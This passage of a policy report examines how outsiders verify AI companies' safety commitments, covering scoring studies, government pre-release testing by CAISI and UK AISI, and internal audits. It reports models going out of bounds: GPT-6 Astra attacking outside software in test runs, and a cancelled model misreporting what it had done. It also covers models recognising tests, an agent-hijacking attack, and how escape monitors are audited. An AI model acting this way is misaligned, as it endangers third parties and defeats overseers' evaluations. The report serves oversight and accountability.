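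### OpenAI's score on model weights

The companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper derives three indicators from this commitment, and OpenAI earned two of the three points.

| What the commitment requires | What the authors found | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | OpenAI described secure research environments that protect weights, among other things | 1 |
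| A "robust insider threat detection program" | No evidence | 0 |
| Access only for people whose job requires it | OpenAI described AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights | 1 |

OpenAI's score on this commitment is therefore 66.7%. The two points also count towards its overall total of 25 out of 30, or 83.3%.

The two scores of one rest on OpenAI's own descriptions. OpenAI would have earned the same point whether AccessManager let fifty people reach the weights or five thousand. The zero is also less clear than it looks. An article cited beside it, "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", suggests that the company was at least recruiting for this kind of work. However, a vacancy doesn't show that a programme existed, and a press article would not have earned the point anyway.

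Anthropic also scored 66.7% on model weights, but for a different pair of indicators. It disclosed an insider risk programme but did not earn the point for limiting access. A reader can't tell from the percentages which of the two companies was more exposed to theft by an employee.

### The results

OpenAI had the highest overall score, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

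Wang and colleagues report slightly different averages in different places. The average is 52% in the abstract of the full version, 54% in the abstract of the shorter version in the conference proceedings, and 53.3% in the results section of both. The sixteen company scores listed in that section average 52.5%. The differences are too small to matter much, and "just over half" is as precise as the study allows.

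The averages for each commitment, from the full version, vary much more.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Reports of weaknesses by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
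| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

On model weights, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other eleven companies earned none. The total is 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%. The results section gives 22.9% for the same commitment, which does not match the paper's table.

The 92% for watermarking is inflated. Several companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and the authors gave them full marks because the promise did not apply to them. Nvidia received four of its fifteen points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 50% to 42%. The authors made no such allowance for model weights, so a company with few weights to protect could get zero, although they acknowledge that this commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly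 do not develop models.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the paper suggests that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The individual scores support this explanation. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, and took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early therefore probably mattered less than being a large frontier developer. Membership also earned points directly, because the paper accepted it as evidence of information sharing, but the two indicators involved account for at most 7 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and everyone else.

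The overall score also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Each indicator counts equally, so the public reporting commitment has three and a half times the weight of the one on bug bounties. If each commitment counts equally instead, OpenAI and Anthropic still score highest, but Microsoft overtakes Google and the average for all companies drops to 48%.

### Inferring conduct from disclosure

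Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish evidence. A zero on one of its indicators is therefore close to proof of a breach, if the model was in scope and the indicator matches the commitment's text. OpenAI lost a point because its report on the o1 model discussed safety problems without fully describing the model's limitations. The indicators cover what a report contains but not when it is published, which later became the issue in a dispute over a late model report from Google.

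For the other seven commitments, a company's silence doesn't show whether it kept its promise. A company that never mentions an insider threat programme may not have one, or may have one that it doesn't want to describe to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues concede that companies may be keeping promises without publishing any evidence, but argue that it is fair to judge them on what they disclose, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies claim to support transparency. They add that at least one company earned each of the three points on model weights, so others could probably disclose as much without making theft easier.

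This is a good argument for publishing more, but a score of zero is not evidence that a company broke its promise. A company that set up an insider threat programme and told nobody has kept its promise. The average score of 17% is evidence that companies disclose very little about protecting their weights, but it does not measure how well they protect them. An auditor with access to unpublished practice could assess that.

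A score of one can also mislead, because a company may publish a policy and then not follow it. The authors' rules make this hard to detect because they exclude press reports. OpenAI earned the point for internal red-teaming with its report on o1, and it could not have lost that point over the Washington Post's account of the rushed testing of GPT-4o, an earlier model. The authors defend this restriction as fair because it lets each company control its score by deciding what to publish, but it also lets companies leave out their failures.

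The authors also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The authors scored this way to hold every company to the same baseline, but cases like this made them question whether such broad commitments mean anything.

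#### Filling gaps in the text

The scores also depend on how Wang and colleagues interpreted wording that the White House and the companies had left vague. Transformer had counted OpenAI's bug bounty as a failure because it excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties, writing that it had expanded the programme to include "model issues" and citing a 2023 announcement that predated Transformer's article.

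In other places the authors were stricter than the text. The 2023 document requires companies to report the safety evaluations they have "conducted". Nvidia published safety results for its flagship model, but the authors gave it a zero because none of the results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. If Nvidia had not run such tests, it had published everything this requirement covers. Not running them might have broken the separate commitment on red-teaming, but the authors had already withheld a point for that commitment.

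The companies promised to help citizens understand AI, but none earned the point for it. Microsoft had produced a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, which the authors rejected because it was a one-time effort, although the commitment doesn't require the help to be sustained.

They answer this kind of objection by saying that every indicator is an excerpt from the document, and that they generally applied the lowest standard they could defend. The rule about sustained effort is hard to reconcile with that answer. Their better answer is that they published every score with its reason and source, so anyone who thinks Nvidia deserved the point on safety evaluations can add it, which brings Nvidia's total to 53.3%.

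Companies interpret the gaps in their own favor. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the scoring criteria required it to share something not already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty that did not specify whether it covered the company's AI systems. The paper recommends that future commitments state what evidence would suffice, and that companies report on each promise, perhaps six months after making it. It praises Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but does not treat the page as proof.

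### The AI Safety Index

Asking companies questions can fill some gaps in what they publish. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories of the White House commitments how they had carried them out, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that their results largely agree with hers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines a questionnaire with public evidence. In April 2026 the institute sent nine companies 35 questions on subjects such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not. xAI also did not answer, for the first time since the index began. The institute's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains,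 such as risk assessment and governance. Each domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the domain scores.

No company did well. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers judged how good each company's practices were, which is different from judging whether it had kept its promises. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the reviewers had weighted all ten equally, adherence would have counted for one sixtieth of the overall score. They could choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate a grade as they can with the White House scores.

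Two other indicators in that domain have even less to do with verifying commitments, because a company could keep every promise it had made to a government and still lose marks on both. One records whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

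The index's reviewers can better account for policies that companies do not follow, because their evidence includes news reports and outside tests of models. Meta's written policy on whistleblowing was reasonable, for example, but the reviewers marked the company down because they had evidence that it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

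The institute can see unpublished practice no better than Wang and colleagues can. It acknowledges that it cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Because companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights, the institute left that subject out of its indicators. Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies a zero on it, so a company with excellent but secret security loses marks in the White House study but not in the index.

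A company's grade can also change slightly between editions without any change in how well it keeps its commitments. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026. In that time the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Any of these changes could have moved the grade by one step.

### Scoring the Seoul commitments

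The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check this part of the commitments directly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the published frameworks. In March 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories, though xAI's was only a draft. The other six were late, and so was xAI if a draft doesn't count.

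A company can also publish a framework that lacks something it promised to include. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared what all sixteen companies had done with the components of the Seoul promise and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one. Meta and xAI were still on METR's list because METR recorded whether a company had a framework, while the Midas Project checked whether it had done everything it promised. The Midas Project also credited several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception by the model.

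The institute's index has the most recent evidence. Its reviewers gave separate grades for safety frameworks, ranging from a B- for Anthropic to an F for Mistral and DeepSeek. According to the index, Z.ai had not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, so on that evidence it broke the promise it made at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu. The case against Mistral is slightly weaker because the institute recommended only that it publish a "full" framework, so it may have published part of one.

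Yet the reviewers gave Z.ai a D- for its frameworks and Mistral an F. The institute explained that Z.ai's grade mostly reflects Chinese regulation, which governs some of the same risks. Counting regulation is a reasonable way to grade safety, but the D- does not mean Z.ai partly complied with the Seoul commitments.

Publication dates also don't show how a company later revises its framework. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous thresholds. A checklist would still show that all four had published a framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the companies' retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

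Computer Weekly reported that the companies also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. A company would break that promise by going ahead with such a system, not just by weakening a pause pledge. A published framework would reveal the breach only if the company disclosed both the risk and its decision to proceed. Weakening the pledge is still a warning sign, because it gives the company more room to go ahead.

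### Where the rankings agree

Only four companies appear in both the White House study and the index. The index scores in the table are out of 4.3.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Index overall, June 2026 | Index grade for safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| Google | 76.7% | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | C- |

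The two rankings differ only in the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose scores in the White House study were one point apart out of 30. With four companies, two random orders would match this closely about one time in six, so the agreement is weak evidence by itself. The Seoul assessments add a little support, since the Midas Project singled out Meta, Mistral and xAI in 2025, and the index placed all three below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a year later.

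The two assessments differ much more in their scores than in their rankings. The 83% and the C measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard under a loosely worded promise, while the institute's reviewers compared companies with what they thought adequate safety would require. OpenAI could have documented most of what it promised in 2023 and still have practices that experts consider inadequate for the models of 2026.

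The rankings also share a bias because they all draw heavily on companies' own publications, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish more than most. The rankings are a fair guide to conduct if companies that publish more are also more careful. But if some companies are just better at documenting their work, the same names would come out on top every time, and another index based on the same documents would not reveal the error.

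## Government tests before release

Government testers can examine material that companies do not publish, including unreleased models. In the United States, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work under agreements with five developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) noted that the new agreements build on earlier voluntary ones.

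None of the five agreements appears to have been published. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* summarises their purpose but does not include their text. Outsiders therefore know who made the promise and who receives the models, but not which models a developer has to hand over, how long before release, or whether it may refuse a request from the testers.

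### From agreement to release

Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access to a model, often a different version from the one it plans to sell. NIST wrote that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If a model refuses every request about cyberattacks, testers learn little about whether it could carry one out.

The testers then give the model questions and simulated tasks, or attack its safeguards to see whether they hold. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

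The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. NIST's announcement doesn't commit either side to publishing the results.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, that year. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after OpenAI released it. They found two previously unknown weaknesses, which they at first thought were harmless because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI presented the case as an example of rapid feedback and repair.

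OpenAI gave CAISI access before release, but the important findings apparently came afterwards. A promise of early access would count as kept, even though it did not protect the product's first users from these weaknesses.

### Access and safety

A government test bears both on whether the developer gave the access it promised and on whether the model is safe. These are separate questions, because a developer can give testers everything they ask for and still release a dangerous model.

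Four records would settle most disputes about access. The table lists them, along with what OpenAI disclosed about UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. The disclosures come from OpenAI's summary of the test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model on 3 September.

| Record | What it would settle | OpenAI's summary of the UK AISI test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date on which working access began | Whether the testers had the model before release, and how long before | No date |
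| Exact version, and which safeguards were on | Whether the testers had the right model | The name "Astra", with no version |
| Days of access, less any interruptions | Whether the testers had the agreed time | Not stated |
| Requests made, and requests refused | Whether the developer withheld anything it had promised | Not stated |

OpenAI's report on release day included UK AISI's findings, so UK AISI had access to the model before the public did. That would fulfill a promise to give some access before release, but outsiders cannot determine whether it would fulfill a more demanding one.

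Both sides should already hold these records, and checking them takes no expertise in AI. The record of refusals is the hardest to interpret without the agreement. If CAISI asks for a version without safeguards and the developer declines, that could be a breach under one agreement but acceptable under another. NIST's word "frequently" suggests that developers do not always supply such versions, but it does not show whether they have to.

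It is also unclear who keeps the government's records. NIST described CAISI in May as industry's primary point of contact for testing, but Axios' sources say no single office runs the reviews under the June 2026 order.

### CAISI's unpublished tests

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break this number down by developer or by whether the tests took place before or after release. The agreements cover both kinds of test, so the figure does not show how many promises developers kept.

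The public can read the results of only a few of these tests. Two reports from late 2024 cover pre-release tests that CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI ran together on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's later reports mostly cover Chinese models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and use American models for comparison. In the DeepSeek report, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking exercises and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

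Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them. Its most detailed published work therefore covers models for which there was no promise of access to verify. The scores for American models help compare capabilities, but they don't show when CAISI received those models or on what terms.

Even this limited publication seems to have stopped. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center no longer published its research and that in August Congress had started asking why. The center had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year was about one eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that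 the center had helped write voluntary guidance for developers, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Political pressure threatens judgments about safety more than it threatens records of access, because dates are harder to distort than assessments of risk. But officials could still keep quiet about a late delivery or a refused request, and outsiders would have no way of finding out.

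### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI publishes much more. Its list of its work includes evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from spring 2026, and a report on GPT-6 Astra dated 28 September.

The institute built a new test for Astra based on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects without permission. It tested whether Astra would go beyond the systems it was supposed to attack. The testers gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every action, so nothing Astra did could reach a real network.

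OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The classifiers that normally block this kind of activity were off during the tests.

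OpenAI's summary, published on release day, had given different figures. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the testers ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different sets of runs, because UK AISI was still experimenting when OpenAI published its report. Anyone citing a single rate for Astra therefore needs to specify the runs and instructions behind it.

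The test also gave good reason to doubt one of OpenAI's main claims about the model, that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. UK AISI found Astra worse than Sol. Both results can be correct, since ordinary coding work differs from a hard hacking exercise with an apparent way out. But a reader who had only OpenAI's comparison would have concluded that Astra was safer in this respect.

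These numbers don't measure how often the public version would misbehave, because the institute switched off safeguards and chose situations likely to cause trouble. In a separate test, it found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would leave out most of what the institute learned.

### What a test can miss

#### Different versions

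The model that testers examine may not be the one the public gets. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, what it called a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received four variants: one ordinary version, one trained without the usual refusals on biology and two with safeguards. If a log recorded only the name "GPT-6 Astra", readers could not tell which version was tested. Even a precise version number is reliable only if the developer is honest, because proving that two copies of a model are identical requires separate technical methods.

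Removing safeguards makes the tested model differ more from the released one, but it lets testers measure the model's full capabilities. In a joint UK–US assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST explained that the testers had turned off safeguards on the American models for this purpose. Such a test can show what might happen if the safeguards failed. To learn whether they do fail, testers also need the version the developer plans to release.

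#### Limited time

A short testing period limits what testers can try. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could run large numbers of tests on only two of those days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because it had so little time. The June 2026 order would allow government tests to be just as short.

UK AISI has found that models achieve more when testers give them more computing power, so a test that is short or uses little computing power can make a model look less capable than it is. In December, the institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, broke into it in all 12 attempts. The typical run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five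 hours*. The institute stressed that the results showed only the model's minimum capabilities.

Testers also make mistakes. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes UK AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more network access than intended. The models still had no login details, so the result remains impressive, but it shows what they can do from inside a network, not whether they could have got in. Readers can account for the error only because UK AISI published it. If CAISI made a similar error in an unpublished test, only the people who saw the results could catch it.

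#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning-effort setting and in 41.1% at another high setting. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% of samples at that second setting. In UK AISI's exercises, Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

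The error could go in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, and so look safer than it is. It might also attack an outside target because it has worked out that the target is fake, in which case the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. UK AISI did not think this possibility was enough to dismiss the result. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is still dangerous if it often mistakes real targets for fake ones, and in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

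The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released Astra. It also based the test on failures already seen in other models. Help Net Security quoted its warning that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question".

### Who can stop a release

Neither institute can block a model's release. OpenAI released Astra on the same day that it published UK AISI's findings, and the institute's own report followed 25 days later. A promise of access lets testers examine a model but leaves the release decision with the developer, so the same-day release did not break one.

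Other parts of the US government have pressed companies to limit access to their models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration made this request in June 2026. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". Anthropic had already revoked access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a rare directive from the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of that department, so its test results might inform such a decision, though it cannot make the decision itself.

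Because of this pressure, a developer might give CAISI "voluntary" early access partly out of fear that refusing would bring a directive. The access would be just as useful to the testers, but it wouldn't be evidence that companies keep promises when nothing forces them to.

Developers can also stop a release themselves. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. UK AISI had examined similar behaviour in the earlier Astra model, but it is not clear whether AISI's findings influenced the decision.

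### The case for voluntary access

The institutes and developers argue that cooperation gets results quickly. NIST wrote that the agreements leave enough flexibility to respond to rapid advances in AI and encourage developers to improve their products. OpenAI said its work with both governments led to stronger safeguards in widely used products. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company would be unlikely to ask for this if it found the testing useless or hostile.

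Voluntary access can also encourage candour. A developer that trusts the testers may give them versions without safeguards, explain how a system works and let them read the model's reasoning. UK AISI learned from Astra's unedited reasoning that the model sometimes identified a reply as automated and went ahead anyway. If the law required access, a developer's lawyers might hand over only what the statute listed. A statute could also take years to cover a new danger, whereas UK AISI turned recent incidents into a new test in time for Astra's release.

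This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it consists mostly of successes that the participants chose to describe, and there is no comparable record of compulsory testing of frontier models. How much testers can see also varies when the developer decides. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access to its next model may also hesitate to publish a damaging result or reveal that the company refused a request. However, UK AISI kept its access after publishing criticism in its report on Astra, and went on to test Astra again and GPT-6.2 Astra.

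Publishing records of access would put little of this cooperation at risk. On the day a developer releases a model, CAISI could publish the date its access began, the version it received, the number of days it had and the number of requests the developer refused. Leaving out test results would keep the classified tests and the weaknesses they found secret, and waiting until release would protect the developer's plans. CAISI could also print the developer's reason for each refusal, since developers might object that a bare count would make a reasonable refusal look like obstruction.

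## Audits and evaluators inside the company

A government test shows how a model behaved during the test, but not whether the developer's staff follow the company's safety procedures for the rest of the year. To learn that, someone has to examine the company's records and question the people who do the work. The six companies that signed the Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Either arrangement could produce strong evidence or almost none, depending on what the outsiders are allowed to see and who controls their work.

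### How an audit of safety controls works

Suppose a developer runs AI agents in closed test environments. These agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Software raises an alert when an agent tries to reach an outside system, and company policy requires an engineer to review each alert within an hour and stop the agent if necessary. An auditor would examine this control in five steps.

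1. Fix the criteria. Before looking at any records, the auditor writes down what counts as success. Here, an engineer must open every alert within an hour, record a decision and stop any agent that has left its environment.
2. Check the design. The auditor asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. If no engineer is on duty at weekends, or if an agent could do serious damage in ten minutes, the design is inadequate.
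3. Sample the operation. The auditor draws past alerts at random and compares each one with the logs to see what the engineer did and when.
4. Report the exceptions. An exception is a case that fails the criteria, such as an alert that waited five hours. The auditor reports how many there were and what caused them.
5. State the level of confidence. Readers need to know how many records the auditor examined and which of the company's statements the auditor took on trust.

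The Accord asks auditors to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", which covers the third step but not clearly the second.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader role for auditors, who would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public.

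The proposal also covers theft of models and user data. The Accord's controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, so an auditor could meet its terms without checking how well the company protects its model weights.

### How many records to examine

If a control fails at random in 5% of cases, each record the auditor draws has a 95% chance of showing no failure. The chance that *n* independent records all show no failure is 0.95^*n*. For 59 records this is just under 0.05, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An auditor who examined only 25 records would see no failures 28% of the time.

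The number of records rises quickly as failures become rarer.

| How often the control fails | Random records needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A clean sample of 59 therefore shows only that the control probably fails less than 5% of the time. A control that failed 1% of the time would pass the same test more often than not. At that rate, if the software raised 20,000 alerts a year, engineers would mishandle about 200 of them. That might be tolerable for expense claims, but it could be far too many for a control meant to stop an agent from attacking another company.

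The calculation is also valid only if the auditor draws at random from a complete set of records. If the company picks the 59 alerts, the result is weak evidence about the rest. Failures may also cluster. Suppose engineers ignored every alert over one holiday weekend, and those alerts made up 0.5% of the year's total. A random sample of 59 would miss the episode about three times in four. An auditor should therefore also check alerts from holidays and the weeks before a launch, and report those findings separately, since they don't represent the whole year.

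Even a complete list of alerts leaves out any attempts the software failed to detect. To check for these, the auditor has to sample the agents' activity logs, or plant harmless test attempts and count how many trigger an alert.

Some controls operate so rarely that auditors do not need to sample. If a developer releases six models in a year, the auditor can examine the safety reviews of all six.

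Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, or to the software around it, can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Automated checks would cover the parts of a system that change quickly, and a release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. An auditor who approved the alert procedure in March would have to look again if the company replaced its monitoring software in April.

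### Who controls the auditor

An auditor can use a sound method and still produce a weak report if the company controls the work. An auditor's independence depends largely on who selects the auditor, who pays, who grants access, who decides what to publish, and who can dismiss the auditor. The table applies these five factors to the Accord. The safeguards for selection, payment, access and publication come from Brundage and colleagues.

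| Condition | The Accord's external auditor | A possible safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | The company chooses, with no government approval | Standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | Not specified, but presumably the company pays | Disclosure of all financial ties, and ways of paying that make the auditor less dependent on the company |
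| Access | Not specified | Access to internal records, systems and staff, in proportion to the confidence the audit is meant to provide |
| Publication | Reports go to a board committee, with no duty to publish | The full report for the board and sometimes regulators, and a summary for everyone else |
| Dismissal | Not specified | Only the board committee can dismiss the auditor, and it must record its reasons |

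The Accord meets none of these conditions in a way that outsiders could check. The National Law Review noted that the Accord also sets no qualifications or independence standard for auditors, but accepted that an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review. Much would depend on the contract. An auditor with guaranteed access and a fixed term would be freer to report bad news, while one who hoped to win next year's contract would have a reason to soften it.

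The board committee is the Accord's best protection, because the auditor reports to directors as well as to the managers whose work is under review. But the Accord does not specify what the committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

#### Objections from audit firms

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells cybersecurity assessments, has criticised these gaps. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argued that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". In her example, an evaluator helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties and undergo independent review of their own work.

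Patrick Sullivan warned in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that auditors who do the work properly risk "being undercut by those who don't." Sullivan is vice president of strategy and innovation at A-LIGN, which sells audits and certifications (A-LIGN, *Patrick Sullivan*).

Both firms could gain from strict rules about who may do this work, especially if the rules favoured accredited firms like them. Their argument is still sound, because a customer who sees only a favourable conclusion can't easily tell a thorough audit from a cursory one, and the cursory one costs less. The firms' interest is a better reason to stop established auditors from writing the rules alone than to have no rules. Desai herself warned against making assessments too expensive for smaller developers.

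It is also unclear which profession should do the work. Desai pointed out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background covers every part of an AI audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms could subcontract or form consortia. For the alert procedure, an accounting firm could check the engineers' response times while a technical group tested whether the software missed any escapes.

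Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that Trump administration officials had distrusted the technical groups best suited to such reviews. Many of the reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. A company might avoid a well-qualified evaluator to please officials, or choose another for its political connections. A published list of qualifications would make either choice easier to spot.

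#### Musk's alternative

Elon Musk has proposed that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze*. He said that companies would no longer be grading their own homework, because competitors would check it and raise the alarm if they saw problems. He admitted that the method would be imperfect, and his rivals had not agreed to it.

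Competitors have the necessary skills and don't rely on fees from the company they are testing. But they have a commercial reason to exaggerate a rival's faults, or to overlook those faults if the rival will soon be testing them in return. Companies would also hesitate to show competitors their internal records. Musk's proposal therefore suits testing models better than auditing controls, and a company that took part would still need an auditor under the Accord.

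#### Who has been hired

None of the six signatories appears to have publicly named its external auditor by mid-December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which reported the agreed deadline of 31 December, does not name any auditors either. This is not a breach, because the deadline has not passed and the companies have not promised to announce whom they hire. But if a company says nothing in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it missed the deadline or hired an auditor privately.

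### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges came before the Accord.

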